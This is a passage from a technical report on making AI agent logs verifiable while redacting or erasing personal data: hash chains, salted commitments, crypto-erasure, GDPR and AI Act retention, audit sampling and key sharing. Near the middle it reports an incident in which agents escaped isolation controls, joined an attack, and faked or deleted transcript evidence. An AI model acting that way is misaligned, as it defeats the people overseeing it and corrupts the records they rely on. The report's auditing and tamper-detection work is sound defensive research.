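The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained its digest. Anchoring added little time to the median event, but the slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder signs an anchor at the end of each epoch. At 100 events per epoch, anchoring 100,000 events would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

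None of these configurations included encryption, and the tests did not cover erasure. Encrypting a short payload probably adds little time, but finding and destroying every copy of an old key is likely to be much harder.

### Hashing the ciphertext in Right to History

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions in a Merkle tree on the user's own computer. For organisations that may have to delete personal data, Zhang proposes encrypting log entries with a separate key for each entity and hashing the ciphertext. PunkGo doesn't implement this yet.

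If the company encrypted the R3 customer's data with a key used only for her, it could destroy that key and make her data unreadable in every trace at once, without searching thousands of traces for her phone number. But a query that returned fifty customers would need fifty keys, so the recorder would have to identify whose data was in each row. It would also have to find her name in an error message or in the agent's own report.

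Because each leaf is a hash of the ciphertext, an attacker can't test a guess at the phone number without the key. But if the company later encrypts the record under a new key, for example because an employee left with a copy of the old one, the new ciphertext won't match the signed tree. The company would have to keep the old ciphertext as well, or have the recorder sign a statement linking the two versions.

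A hash of the ciphertext may also fail to prove what the original text was. AES-GCM and several other common ciphers are not key-committing, meaning someone can construct a ciphertext that decrypts without error under two different keys. A dishonest company that encrypts its own records could prepare such a ciphertext, sign its hash, and later give the auditor whichever key produces the more convenient text.

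This trick is hard to do with a line such as "214 passed, 0 failed", because the text under the second key would be mostly random characters. It is easier with images and other files if the programs that open them skip meaningless sections, since each key can then reveal a different part. A recorder outside the company's control could prevent the trick by choosing the keys itself. Otherwise, the signed record should include a digest of the key. The digest won't expose the key, because the key is too long to guess.

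| Design | What the log's digest covers | What the holder must destroy | Can someone test guesses afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ* | The content | Every copy of the ciphertext | Yes, if the digest has no salt |
| Agent Flight Recorder | The unencrypted payload | The epoch key and the master secret | Yes, if the unknown part is short |
| Right to History | The ciphertext | The entity's key | No |
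| Salted commitment, with the text and salt encrypted together | The salt and the text | The key | No |

In the last row, the recorder signs a salted commitment to the text, then encrypts the text and salt together under a random key. Destroying that key makes both unrecoverable. The holder can re-encrypt the record without affecting the signature, and the commitment binds the recorder to one text even if the cipher is not key-committing. This design seems the best choice for most traces.

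### Copies that survive

Crypto-erasure fails if a copy of the key survives. A backup of the key store could contain one, and overwriting a key on a solid-state drive may leave the old bytes in place for a while, because these drives often write new data elsewhere. An auditor who received R3's key last year may also have kept it. The company should therefore assume that it cannot erase what it has already disclosed.

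A cipher that resists all known attacks today may not resist them in ten years. If someone breaks it, every surviving copy of the ciphertext becomes readable even though the key is gone. The holder should therefore destroy the key, delete the ciphertext wherever it can, and never put ciphertext on a public ledger. Companies often protect these keys by encrypting them with a public-key method such as RSA, which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. An attacker who copied both the encrypted records and the encrypted keys could keep them until such a computer exists, then decrypt the keys and read the records.

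The agent may also have copied the secret into other text. Many agents keep a long-term memory of summaries and facts that a model writes from earlier conversations. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted secrets in conversations, let a model write such a memory, and then erased the original messages. They assumed an attacker had every file and all the current keys. With their largest model, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. When each object or period had its own key and the researchers destroyed the relevant key, the attacker still recovered 67. The memory library they used, mem0, also wrote the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

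Their own system, Linera, reduced the number to zero. It computes each summary's key from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote the summary. If the company destroys one message's key, nobody can decrypt any summary written with that message in context, and the company doesn't have to find those summaries first. The keys of the original messages come from a tree of seeds, so the company can destroy one without affecting the others.

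This method also erases harmless text. In the five-record trace, the model's context included R0 to R3 when it wrote R4, so erasing R3 would make R4 unreadable too, although R4 contains no phone number. If a company erases a random share p of the messages, a summary based on f of them survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. Erasing 1% would destroy about 4% of summaries based on four messages and 63% of those based on 100. Ameur and colleagues measured losses of 3.8% when the model was given four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions.

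An agent working on a long task sees hundreds of earlier records, so Linera's rule would destroy most of the trace's usefulness as evidence. The rule suits agent memory better, because the model can rewrite lost summaries from the messages that remain. For traces, the company could search the later records and the agent's memory for the value before destroying its key. The search would miss paraphrases, but it would leave R4 intact.

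*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works and found that research on agent memory puts more emphasis on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or deleting it.

### Logs with verifiable deletion

A holder could use a retention policy as an excuse to delete an inconvenient record early. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 tamper-evident log addresses this problem. Its Merkle tree can carry information about the records, such as when the holder may delete them. Zhang cites the log for its short proofs, which need only 3 KB for a log of 80 million events.

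Suppose a log contains four traces from 1 March 2026. T0, T1 and T3 are routine and may expire on 31 March. T2 involved a payment, so the company must keep it until 1 March 2027. The recorder gives each leaf its expiry date, and each parent the later of its children's two dates:

```
                root
              /      \
     A: 31 Mar 2026    B: 1 Mar 2027
        /    \            /    \
      T0      T1        T2      T3
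```

The root is a hash of A, B and both dates. In April, the holder can delete T0 and T1 with their leaf digests, and keep only A and its date. A verifier recomputes the root and sees that everything under A was due to expire by 31 March. If the holder deletes T2 and offers only B, B's date shows that at least one trace under B should still exist. The holder can delete the text of T3, but must keep its digest and date so that verifiers can check T2.

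The expiry dates are only as reliable as the recorder. If the company controls the recorder, it could set a failed test run to expire after one day. After the deletion, nobody can check whether A's date was the later of the two. An auditor should therefore compare a sample of the dates with the retention policy while the records still exist. The company also needs a signed exception to delete data before its expiry date, such as when a customer asks for erasure.

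In a simpler log, a digest can remain after its record is deleted. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (Soto and Soto, 2026) describes a network for institutions such as trade unions, in which each institution keeps its own records and sends out only hashes, signatures, credentials and limited metadata. When an institution erases a record, later records still contain its hash, which Soto and Soto call a dangling pointer. The chain remains intact, but the pointer doesn't show whether the institution was allowed to delete the record.

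### Legal duties to delete and to keep

Under the storage limitation principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep data that identifies people, such as a trace like R3, only for as long as its purpose requires. People can also ask a company to erase their data, and the company normally has one month to respond. With a 30-day raw tier, the original will often expire in about that time, but the law still requires the company to act without undue delay. The redacted copy may still identify the person through a pseudonym or an unusual detail, so the company has to check it too.

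The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that the company needs for a legal claim or must keep under another law, such as the EU's AI Act. Zhang cites Article 12 of the Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 19, which sets a minimum retention period of six months. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A coding agent that repairs a billing program probably isn't high-risk.

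Zhang gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Zhang suggests that the duty to keep logs may let a company refuse an erasure request. This argument is fairly strong for an entry showing that the agent queried the customer database. It is much weaker for the phone number that the query returned, because the Act requires records of events, not of every value in a tool's output. A redacted trace kept for a year would therefore probably meet the six-month minimum, as long as it still showed what the system did. Keeping only digests after 30 days probably wouldn't meet it, because nobody can reconstruct the events from digests.

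The European Data Protection Board advises keeping identifying data in ordinary systems and putting only proofs on a blockchain, which fits this scheme. Agent Flight Recorder, for example, puts only a 32-byte root and a link to the previous root on a public blockchain for each epoch. But it isn't clear that destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and whether someone can link the remaining metadata to a person. They present the method as a practical measure and don't claim it satisfies the law.

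### Why no digest can prove deletion

A digest can show that a text existed and that a copy matches it, but not that every copy is gone, because copying a file changes neither the file nor its digest. A company could present the same log whether it deleted R3 or moved it to another disk. A signed statement that the company destroyed a key is useful if it later turns out to be false, but it doesn't prove that the key was destroyed.

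The Dragos study tested such promises by looking for signs that someone had kept or read the data. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model. They planted each secret in only one request, so any later use of it identified the route that had leaked it (McDaniel, *Dragos Canary Study*, 2026). *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings were ignored, in addition to the three breaches.

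Several companies can handle the same request on its way to a model, and each can read all of it. One router forwarded requests to an undisclosed marketplace, and several hundred routes passed through a system that the researchers couldn't identify. According to McDaniel, a privacy setting binds only the first company in the chain. Some visits to links that the researchers had planted came two or three days after the request, so someone had kept at least the links for that long.

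*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* reports that in two of the three breaches, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR does not stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive. One AI lab also extracted links from more than half of the prompts the researchers sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for ZDR or no data collection.

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-data-retention (ZDR) list, some only as a precaution. Two days later, the model developer MiniMax explained that its security software had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests into a log and automatically visited some of them. Some of these requests were marked for ZDR. MiniMax said it had switched this off for the affected routes and deleted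 the addresses from the log. Outsiders cannot confirm the deletion. The security log was separate from MiniMax's prompt storage, so a policy for prompt storage could easily miss the log.

Planted secrets can reveal that a provider kept prompts it promised to delete, but they can't confirm that it deleted them. Suppose an intruder steals a collection of keys, 44 of them planted, and tries one in ten at random. The chance that the intruder uses at least one planted key is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99%. But if a provider keeps the prompts on a backup disk and nobody tries the keys, the researchers see nothing. OpenRouter is adapting the method for regular testing, and endpoints must pass validation before they return to the ZDR list. A pass would be weak evidence that a provider deletes prompts.

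Protected hardware can provide somewhat better evidence of deletion. The chip generates the key, never releases it, and runs published code that erases it on a fixed date. An auditor can check the chip's signed report of which program it ran. If the raw trace was always encrypted outside the chip, erasing the key leaves nothing readable. But the recorder, the agent and the model provider handled R3 unencrypted before it reached the chip, and the report doesn't cover their copies.

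## Which claims can still be checked after redaction or expiry

When a raw trace expires, the company may still have a redacted copy, or only digests and signatures. Whether that is enough to check a claim depends on what the claim is. The table covers the two claims in R4 and two others: that the configuration file in R1 had particular contents, and that the agent had permission to run the query in R3. It assumes that the recorder was honest, used salted commitments, and anchored the root and the number of records when the run ended. It also assumes that a gateway signed a receipt when it allowed the query, and that the recorder stored this receipt in R3.

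| Claim | Full trace | Redacted, with commitments | Digests only, holder has the text | Digests only, text expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | Yes, from R2 | Yes, if R2 stays visible | Not until the holder opens R2 | Only if someone kept R2 and its salt |
| The agent changed no customer record | Yes, if the recorder saw every database write | Only if everything that could show a write stays visible | Not until the holder opens every record | Only if someone kept the whole trace and its salts |
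| The file had particular contents | Yes | Yes, for the visible lines | Yes, for someone with a copy, once the holder supplies the salt | Only for someone with both a copy and the salt |
| The agent had permission to run the query | Yes, from the receipt and the policy | Yes, if the receipt stays visible | Not until the holder opens the receipt | Only if someone kept the receipt, its salt and the policy |

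### Test results and file contents

The holder can hide R1 and R3 completely and still prove R2 with an inclusion proof. R2 shows that the tests passed when the command ran, but the agent could have broken the program afterwards. If R2 also contains digests of the code and the test files, the customer can compare them with the delivered code and its own copy of the tests, without needing R1 or R3.

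A verifier with only digests knows how many records the run had but nothing about the tests. The holder can open R2 at any time until it deletes the text. After that, only someone who already had R2 and its salt could prove the result. The company can easily avoid this loss, because "214 passed, 0 failed" contains no secrets. A command, a test summary and a salt might take 200 bytes. At 1,000 runs a day, seven years of this data would total about 0.5 gigabytes, so the company could keep it in the proofs tier.

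A redacted copy of the file in R1 proves what the visible lines say, such as the address of the test database. A customer with an unredacted copy could also check the hidden password line, but only with its salt. Under the retention scheme in the previous section, the company deletes that salt after 30 days, and then nobody can check the line, even with an exact copy of the file. An unsalted digest would let anyone with a copy check it indefinitely. That would suit a long private source file, which nobody could guess, but not a short file with a password.

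A copy that matches the digest is strong evidence, but a mismatch is hard to interpret. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that two systems can hash different bytes for what they both treat as the same event. A different line ending is enough to cause this. If nobody has a copy, the digest shows only that some text existed by the time of the anchor, not who wrote it or whether it was true.

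### Claims about the whole run

A verifier needs to see every database command to check the claim that the agent changed no customer record, so the claim can't be checked if R3 is withheld entirely. If the holder hides only the email address and phone number, the verifier can still read the command and see that it only fetched data.

Sometimes the verifier needs a command's output as well as the command itself. A command that runs a script called cleanup.sh doesn't reveal what the script did, and the only sign of a change may be an output line such as "1 row updated". Withholding that output would leave the verifier unable to check the claim, even if every other record stayed visible.

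A claim that depends on every record in a trace becomes harder to check as the trace gets longer. Suppose a run has 200 records, and each independently has a 1% chance of losing something the verifier needs. The probability that a claim can still be checked is 99% if it depends on one record, but 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, if it depends on all 200.

The recorder can avoid this problem by computing the answer while it still has the text. At the end of the run, it could count the writes that the database logged under the agent's account and sign an entry saying "customer rows changed: 0". The verifier would then need only this short entry, which contains no personal data and which the company could keep for years. This would work only if the verifier trusted the recorder's count and the agent had a database account that nobody else used.

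### Permission and execution

The gateway's receipt for the query in R3 shows that a policy allowed it. Farley warns against reading an "allow" receipt as evidence that the tool ran, since the gateway issues it before the call. The action might have failed, or the agent might never have tried it. To record what happened, the software needs to issue another receipt after the call returns.

| Receipts the verifier has | What they establish |
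|---|---|
| "Allow" only | A policy permitted the action |
| "Allow" and an execution receipt | The action ran with permission, if both receipts describe the same request |
| "Deny" only | A policy refused the action, which could still have run by another route |
| Execution receipt only | The action ran, with no evidence of permission |

An agent could get permission to read one customer's record and then send a command that changes it. *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026), a proposal on the Internet Engineering Task Force's site, addresses this with two records: a "Permit", which contains the authorisation and a commitment to the exact request the software will send, and a "Closure Record", which contains the outcome.

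When a request contains personal data, the approval and execution records can each store a commitment to it made with the same salt. A verifier can then check that the approved and executed requests match without reading either. If each record used a new salt, the commitments would differ even for identical requests, and the holder would have to reveal the request and both salts to show a match. The component that sends the request has to compute the second commitment from what it actually sends. Otherwise, a match is only weak evidence that the approved request was the one executed.

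A permission is also hard to judge without the policy that granted it. Farley's receipts can include a digest of the policy files, and Farley specifies how to compute the digest and publish the files so that an outsider can check them. If the company deletes an old policy after updating it, the old receipts show only that some policy allowed the action. The company should therefore keep each version as long as any receipt refers to it.

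Farley recommends rejecting receipts more than 24 hours old when someone presents them as current permission. In an audit, that rule would reject almost every receipt, so Farley advises auditors to report a receipt's age instead.

### Missing endings and divergent histories

Suppose the company ran the tests again after R4 and logged the result, "9 failed", in a sixth record, R5. As with any hash chain, the holder can delete R5 without breaking the links between the other records. Farley notes that people can easily mistake a chain's protection against gaps in the middle for proof that no records are missing, although the record an operator most wants to hide is usually the latest one.

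A signed closing entry would expose the deletion, but the holder could delete that entry too and say the recorder crashed. The recorder therefore has to anchor the number of records and the final digest. Farley says that without that anchor, a verifier should report only that the records it received are intact.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a recorder called RuntimeGuard-AI that gives the calling program a signed receipt for each policy decision. In one mode, it returns the receipt before the record is safely on disk, so a crash can destroy the record. In another, it waits for the disk. Waiting raised the median time from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. Each receipt records whether the recorder waited. A customer who kept the receipt can demand the matching record, and if the receipt shows that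 the record was safely stored, the company can't plausibly blame an ordinary crash for losing it.

RuntimeGuard-AI also numbers its records and rejects any gap when it restarts. It groups records into epochs and signs a statement for each, giving the number of records, the first and last sequence numbers, and the digest of the previous statement. The holder can still suppress records before the recorder signs the epoch, or restore an older copy of the whole log.

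The company should number its runs as well as the records in them. Otherwise it could let an agent attempt a task three times, delete the two failed runs, and present the third, whose records are all genuine, as the only attempt.

Whoever controls the signing key can also create two histories, one in which R2 contains "214 passed" and another in which it contains "9 failed". The company could show the first to the customer and the second to its insurer, each with valid signatures, links and counts. The customer and the insurer would discover this if they compared the 32-byte roots, which they can do without revealing any of the text. They could also rely on a witness, an independent party that signs each new root and refuses to sign a conflicting one. A public log helps only if someone checks it for two roots from the same run.

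| Safeguard | Deletion from the middle | Deletion from the end | Two histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or sequence numbers | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Signed number of records | Detected | Detected, if the verifier receives the number | Missed |
| Anchor outside the holder's control | Detected | Detected, up to the last anchor | Detected, if both verifiers check the same anchor |
| Witnesses that compare roots | Detected | Detected, up to the last comparison | Detected |

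None of these can recover an event that the recorder never captured. Brömme suggests comparing the log with an expected set of events from an independent source. For R3, that source could be the database server's list of queries. For the agent's messages, it could be the model provider's bill, which shows how many calls the company paid for.

The agent may also try to change the record. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a 2026 incident at OpenAI. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents got around their isolation controls, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigators found attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence, and they also found a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. A digest anchored outside the agents' reach would expose later edits, but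 not a fake tool call that the recorder accepted as real.

### Using redaction to hide failures

A holder can also hide "9 failed" by labelling the line as a password, which leaves the chain, the count and the signature intact. With Farley's receipts, a company could reveal an entry marking the agent's identity "satisfied" and withhold one marking the customer's consent "failed". Farley therefore tells verifiers never to assume they have seen every entry.

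The simplest way to limit what the holder of a trace can hide is to mark each redaction visibly and state the reason. An auditor can then ask, for example, why a test summary contained a password. Fixed fields, such as a test command's exit code, also help.

Auditors can also compare redaction rates. Suppose the company hides 2% of output lines from test runs with an exit code of 0, and 20% from runs with an exit code of 1. The difference gives the auditor a good reason to open some of the hidden lines from the failed runs, though it could be innocent, because failing programs often print settings and error details that contain secrets.

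Mistaken redactions can make deliberate ones hard to recognise. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) re-examined 4,648 messages that a data provider had redacted from tutoring transcripts. In 65% of them, at least one redaction covered something that wasn't personal data. Among supposed phone numbers, the figure was 93%, because the software often mistook numbers in maths problems for identifiers. Test results also contain many numbers, so a dishonest company could hide a few failures among many such errors and blame the detector for all of them. More precise detection would therefore make redacted traces easier to audit as well as to read.

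### Random audits of the raw text

Suppose a trace has N redactions, k of them improper, and an auditor opens n at random to compare the hidden text with the stated reasons. The chance of finding at least one improper redaction is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 1,000 redactions, 10 improper ones and a sample of 100:

P = 1 − (900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991) ≈ 1 − 0.347 = 65.3%

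| Improper redactions among 1,000 | Auditor opens 100 | Auditor opens 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 65.3% | 97.2% |
| 50 | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single improper redaction, the auditor would have to open 950 of the 1,000.

The auditor can improve these odds by opening every redaction in the test results and database commands. If there are 40 of these, opening all of them and 60 others at random would certainly expose a test failure hidden among the 40. Choosing all 100 at random would have a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance of catching at least one of ten improper redactions elsewhere would fall from 65% to 48%, which seems a good trade.

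When checking a sample, the auditor should count only redactions that hide something unfavourable to the company, since honest false positives may be common. If the company says it has lost a salt and can't open a redaction, the auditor should treat that as a failed check. If raw traces are kept for 30 days, an auditor who comes once a quarter can open only the last month's redactions, so the auditor needs to draw samples at least monthly.

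### Protecting know-how by rewriting traces

Some companies want to publish traces without teaching competitors how their agents work. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) describes a system for this. It is unrelated to the transcript scrubber and personal-data benchmark with similar names. The system protects "skills", the instructions and scripts that an agent follows for specialised work, which may include a formula for valuing a company or a threshold for screening drugs.

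RedAct protects a trace in these steps:

1. A language model reads the task and the private skill files, then lists the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and checks that need protection.
2. A person removes duplicates from the list.
3. A second model rewrites the agent's turns in vaguer terms. Its instructions are to keep the order of events, evidence of tool use, final answers and fields that a verifier needs.
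4. Software rejects the result if its format is invalid or the final answer has changed.

Xu, He and Fung tested RedAct on 75 long tasks with 154 skills. Agents passed 68.0% of the intermediate checks on average without the skills and 76.5% with them. Agents that learned from raw traces passed 71.8% to 73.7%, depending on the method, so they gained 45% to 67% of the skills' benefit. Agents that learned from protected traces passed 65.5% to 67.5%, slightly less than agents with no skills.

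The list of protected items was essential. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting without the list still let one method recover 52% of the benefit. Even with the list, 29.4% of the protected items remained in the published traces.

The protected traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the final answers, tool names, required file paths and output fields. This measures whether particular items survived, which is easier to establish than whether an auditor could find a mistake. Two people rated 50 protected traces for audit usability and gave them an average of 6.48 out of 10. On their scale, 5 to 6 meant that a reader could roughly follow the agent but not locate specific errors, and 7 to 8 meant that the main workflow was clear but some details were missing. They didn't rate the raw traces, so it is unclear how much the rewriting reduced usability.

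RedAct's output is poor evidence for a suspicious verifier. The rewriting instructions forbid brackets and the word "REDACTED", so the reader can't see where the text changed. RedAct can also add watermarks, which are small habits that show up later in a model trained on the traces. One watermark inserts an invented result along with a command that inspects the computer, so a verifier checking which commands the agent ran would get a false answer.

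The rewritten text also no longer matches the recorder's commitments. SlotGuard's replacements break the match too, but the holder can restore the original from a local table. Xu, He and Fung describe no such table for RedAct. A company could publish the rewritten trace, labelled as a summary, and keep the signed original for auditors. It could also attach the test results word for word, with inclusion proofs, since test results rarely reveal a trade secret.

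### Checking a sealed trace with a fixed program

When the relevant text survives, software can check some claims without human judgement. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Actions with Receipts* (2026) on agents that answer questions from documents. Their recorder seals each run and creates a receipt for each claim in the answer. The receipt contains the claim's exact position in the answer, the source passage and its version, and a digest of everything the agent did up to that point. A fixed program recomputes all these links without running the agent again.

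Linking the receipts prevents a company from combining genuine pieces of different runs, such as this R4 with R2 from another day. The program detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap claims, sources or runs. Attempts to move a claim were caught 18% of the time when the citation and trace were kept separately, 23% when they also shared a run number, and 99% with the linked receipts. Checking a receipt took about half a millisecond.

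The program can't tell whether the source supports the claim. In another test, it rejected all 144 tampered receipts, but a simple word-matching check accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it. A stricter check wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a set of 384 pairs. Hu and colleagues therefore report the two results separately, and a verifier should do the same with R4. A valid link to R2 shows where the claim came from, but someone still has to read "214 passed, 0 failed" to judge whether it supports the claim.

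Redaction would break these receipts as designed. The digest covers all earlier events as one text, so masking the password in R1 would change the digest even for a claim that depends only on R2. A Merkle root over salted records would solve this. Replacing a 12-character password with a longer marker would also shift the positions of any claims after it in that text. The method assumes that the recorder is honest.

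### How redaction affects reviewers

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on how redaction affects automated reviewers. The researchers created workflows that processed customer records and introduced faults into 210 of 240 runs. For example, one workflow returned 16 records from customer B when it should have returned 64 from customer A. A rule-based program read different versions of each trace, looked for the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers applied the repair and checked the output.

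| Version of the trace | Wrong-customer faults found, of 60 | Correct output after repair, of 210 | Customer identified, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 60 | 210 | 65 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 0 | 140 | 225 |
| Sensitive fields removed | 0 | 140 | 221 |
| Comparison facts | 60 | 210 | 0 |

Pattern-based redaction replaced both customers' identifiers with the same kind of marker, so the program couldn't check whether they matched. It also left notifications containing encoded email addresses that an attacker could decode. The attacker identified fewer customers from the raw traces only because those traces exposed several customers at once and didn't show which one the request concerned.

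Comparison facts are statements that the exporter computes before removing the identities, such as "no row belongs to the requested customer". Like the signed count of changed rows suggested earlier, they require the reader to trust whoever computes them. Pseudonyms that stayed consistent within each run performed as well as comparison facts in this test. In a smaller test with a separately written program, 42 of 42 outputs were correct with pseudonyms, 39 with comparison facts, and 28 with ordinary redaction.

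An attacker who knew how many rows each customer had could still identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version of the trace the company shared. Removing certain counts from the comparison-fact version stopped this without reducing the original program's repairs. But the workflows were synthetic, and the comparison facts suited the kinds of faults the researchers had introduced.

Language models also seem to struggle to find the cause of a failure in a reduced trace. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) gave models traces of runs in which a fault at one step caused a failure at a later one. With full traces, the models identified the faulty step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. With only metadata or either of two reduced formats, they still detected nearly all the failures but found the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time. Removing the content of the agents' decisions reduced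 that rate to zero for every model. If a company shares only metadata, an auditor may therefore be able to see that a run failed but not who or what caused it.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the type of fault in sanitised traces. The best model was right 24.8% of the time, and the models almost never noticed from a single trace that an agent had bypassed a safety check. The results include no comparison with raw traces, so they don't show how much the sanitising contributed to the errors.

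Redaction does little harm when the task doesn't depend on the removed text. For example, the method for attributing text to agents in *When Only the Final Text Survives* lost a little accuracy in only two of nine settings. Older research on network logs found a similar pattern. *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection* (2007) reports that most fields had no effect on attack detection however the researchers anonymised them, and that the choice of field mattered more than the method. *On the Utility of Anonymized Flow Traces for Anomaly Detection* (2008) found that detection worsened when anonymisation removed fine detail from three weeks of an internet provider's data.

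There seems to be no published experiment comparing human reviewers' accuracy on raw and redacted agent traces. The nearest evidence is an opinion survey reported in *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024), in which 38.1% of respondents said that anonymising logs had a significant effect on their usefulness and 33.3% said the effect was moderate. A proper test would give two groups of auditors traces of the same faulty runs, raw for one group and redacted for the other, and count how many faults each group found.

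## Who may read the raw records

When a redacted trace doesn't contain enough to settle a claim, someone has to read the original. In the five-record trace, that person could see a live database password and a customer's contact details. Several parties could assert a right to read the original, and each would need different parts.

| Party | What it needs | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, the company that runs the agent | The whole trace for a short time, to find faults and replace leaked keys | Staff can misuse live credentials, and the company can hide its own failures |
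| Customer | The commands and outputs that affected its systems | It may see other customers' data or the operator's methods |
| Person named in the data | The lines about that person | An impostor could request someone else's data |
| Model provider | The text the model has to process, and flagged sessions for abuse checks | It holds many companies' secrets in one place |
| Outside evaluator | Enough raw text to test the company's conclusions | It becomes another target, and may depend on the company's goodwill |
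| Regulator | The records of the event under investigation | Its archive would hold secrets from a whole industry |
| Court | Whatever bears on the dispute | Opposing lawyers and experts read it, and some may end up in public filings |

Few of these parties need a whole trace. Under European data protection law, for example, the customer in R3 can ask for a copy of her own data, but that doesn't entitle her to the password in R1 or to other people's rows.

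The operator normally has the text before anyone encrypts it, so access rules mostly determine who else can read it. Emirdag expects auditors, regulators, insurers and business partners to verify records after the event, without the operator's cooperation. But the independent custodian in Emirdag's design receives only digests of the agent's input and output, with optional summaries, so a regulator who wants the text still has to ask the operator. The custodian could instead keep an encrypted copy of the raw trace that it can't open alone.

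### Encrypting a record for named readers

The recorder encrypts R3 once with a random key, then encrypts that key separately with the customer's public key and the custodian's. With a common method, this adds about 80 bytes per reader. Each reader uses a private key to recover the random key and open the record. Someone who stores the file but has neither private key can't read it.

The holder can add a reader later by encrypting the same random key again for that reader, but a removed reader may have kept the key or the text. Each record should have its own key, as in Agent Flight Recorder.

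### Splitting a key between several people

A reader with sole control of a key can leak it, lose it or refuse to use it. Adi Shamir's secret sharing, published in 1979, divides a key among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it, while fewer than k learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 42, and any two of three people should be able to rebuild it. The software picks a random slope, here 15, and computes points on the line f(x) = 42 + 15x, with arithmetic modulo 97:

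- The operator gets f(1) = 57.
- The customer gets f(2) = 72.
- The custodian gets f(3) = 87.

The customer and the custodian can subtract their values to find the slope, 87 − 72 = 15, and then work back to the key, 72 − 2 × 15 = 42. The customer knows only one point, and a line through that point could give any key from 0 to 96. Real systems use much larger numbers. To require k people, the software replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1.

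The table assumes that each person independently has a 2% chance per year of leaking a key or share, and a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to help when asked.

| Arrangement | A thief can open the record | Nobody can open it when asked |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the key | 2% | 5% |
| Three people each hold the whole key | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.12% | 0.7% |
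| All three must agree | 0.0008% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three key shares is better on both counts than a single key. It also lets the customer and the custodian open R3 over the operator's objection, whereas requiring all three gives the operator a veto. But if the operator chooses and pays the custodian, the operator may effectively control two shares.

When a decryption key is split into shares, whoever rebuilds the key can keep it. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each person use their share to compute part of the decryption. The combined parts decrypt one record without anyone seeing the whole key.

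### Time limits and a log of readings

A gateway can open records for a reader without handing over any keys. If an auditor wants to see R3, the process could work like this:

1. The people who control access sign a permission that names the auditor, the record, the reason and an expiry time, such as 48 hours.
2. The gateway checks the permission and adds a signed entry to its own hash chain, stating who is about to read which record.
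3. It sends the digest of that entry to the customer, then decrypts R3 and displays it.
4. After 48 hours, it refuses further requests.

The gateway must write the entry before it shows the text, or a crash could leave a reading unrecorded. The entry should contain the record number but none of the record's text, so that the access log doesn't collect secrets too. Sending the digest to the customer prevents the operator from later deleting the entry without anyone noticing.

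The access log does not record anyone who reaches the storage and keys by another route, such as a database administrator. The auditor can also keep screenshots after the time limit on access expires.

### Reading rooms

A reading room makes copying harder because readers work on the host's computers and someone checks any notes and results they want to take out. The New York Times and other publishers used such a room to search OpenAI's training data for their copyright lawsuit against the company. OpenAI provided laptops in a single room in San Francisco, which the court called "a very, very tightly controlled environment".

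In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and its engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI says the motion mischaracterises events and complains about practices that are routine in heavily contested cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

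Someone who reads the raw records in a room run by the other side depends on that side's computers. An independent host would be better, with an agreed list of software and a backup of the reader's work. The person who checks what leaves the room should also have to give a written reason for each deletion, because they could otherwise remove an embarrassing finding during a check for passwords.

### Receipts that only the agent's owner can read

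An operator that controls the only trace can alter it before anyone else gets access. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent calls should keep a record too. In this protocol, called Sello, each service signs a receipt and encrypts it to the agent's owner, the party the agent acts for. The operator may be a different company. If R3 came from an outside database service, Sello would work as follows:

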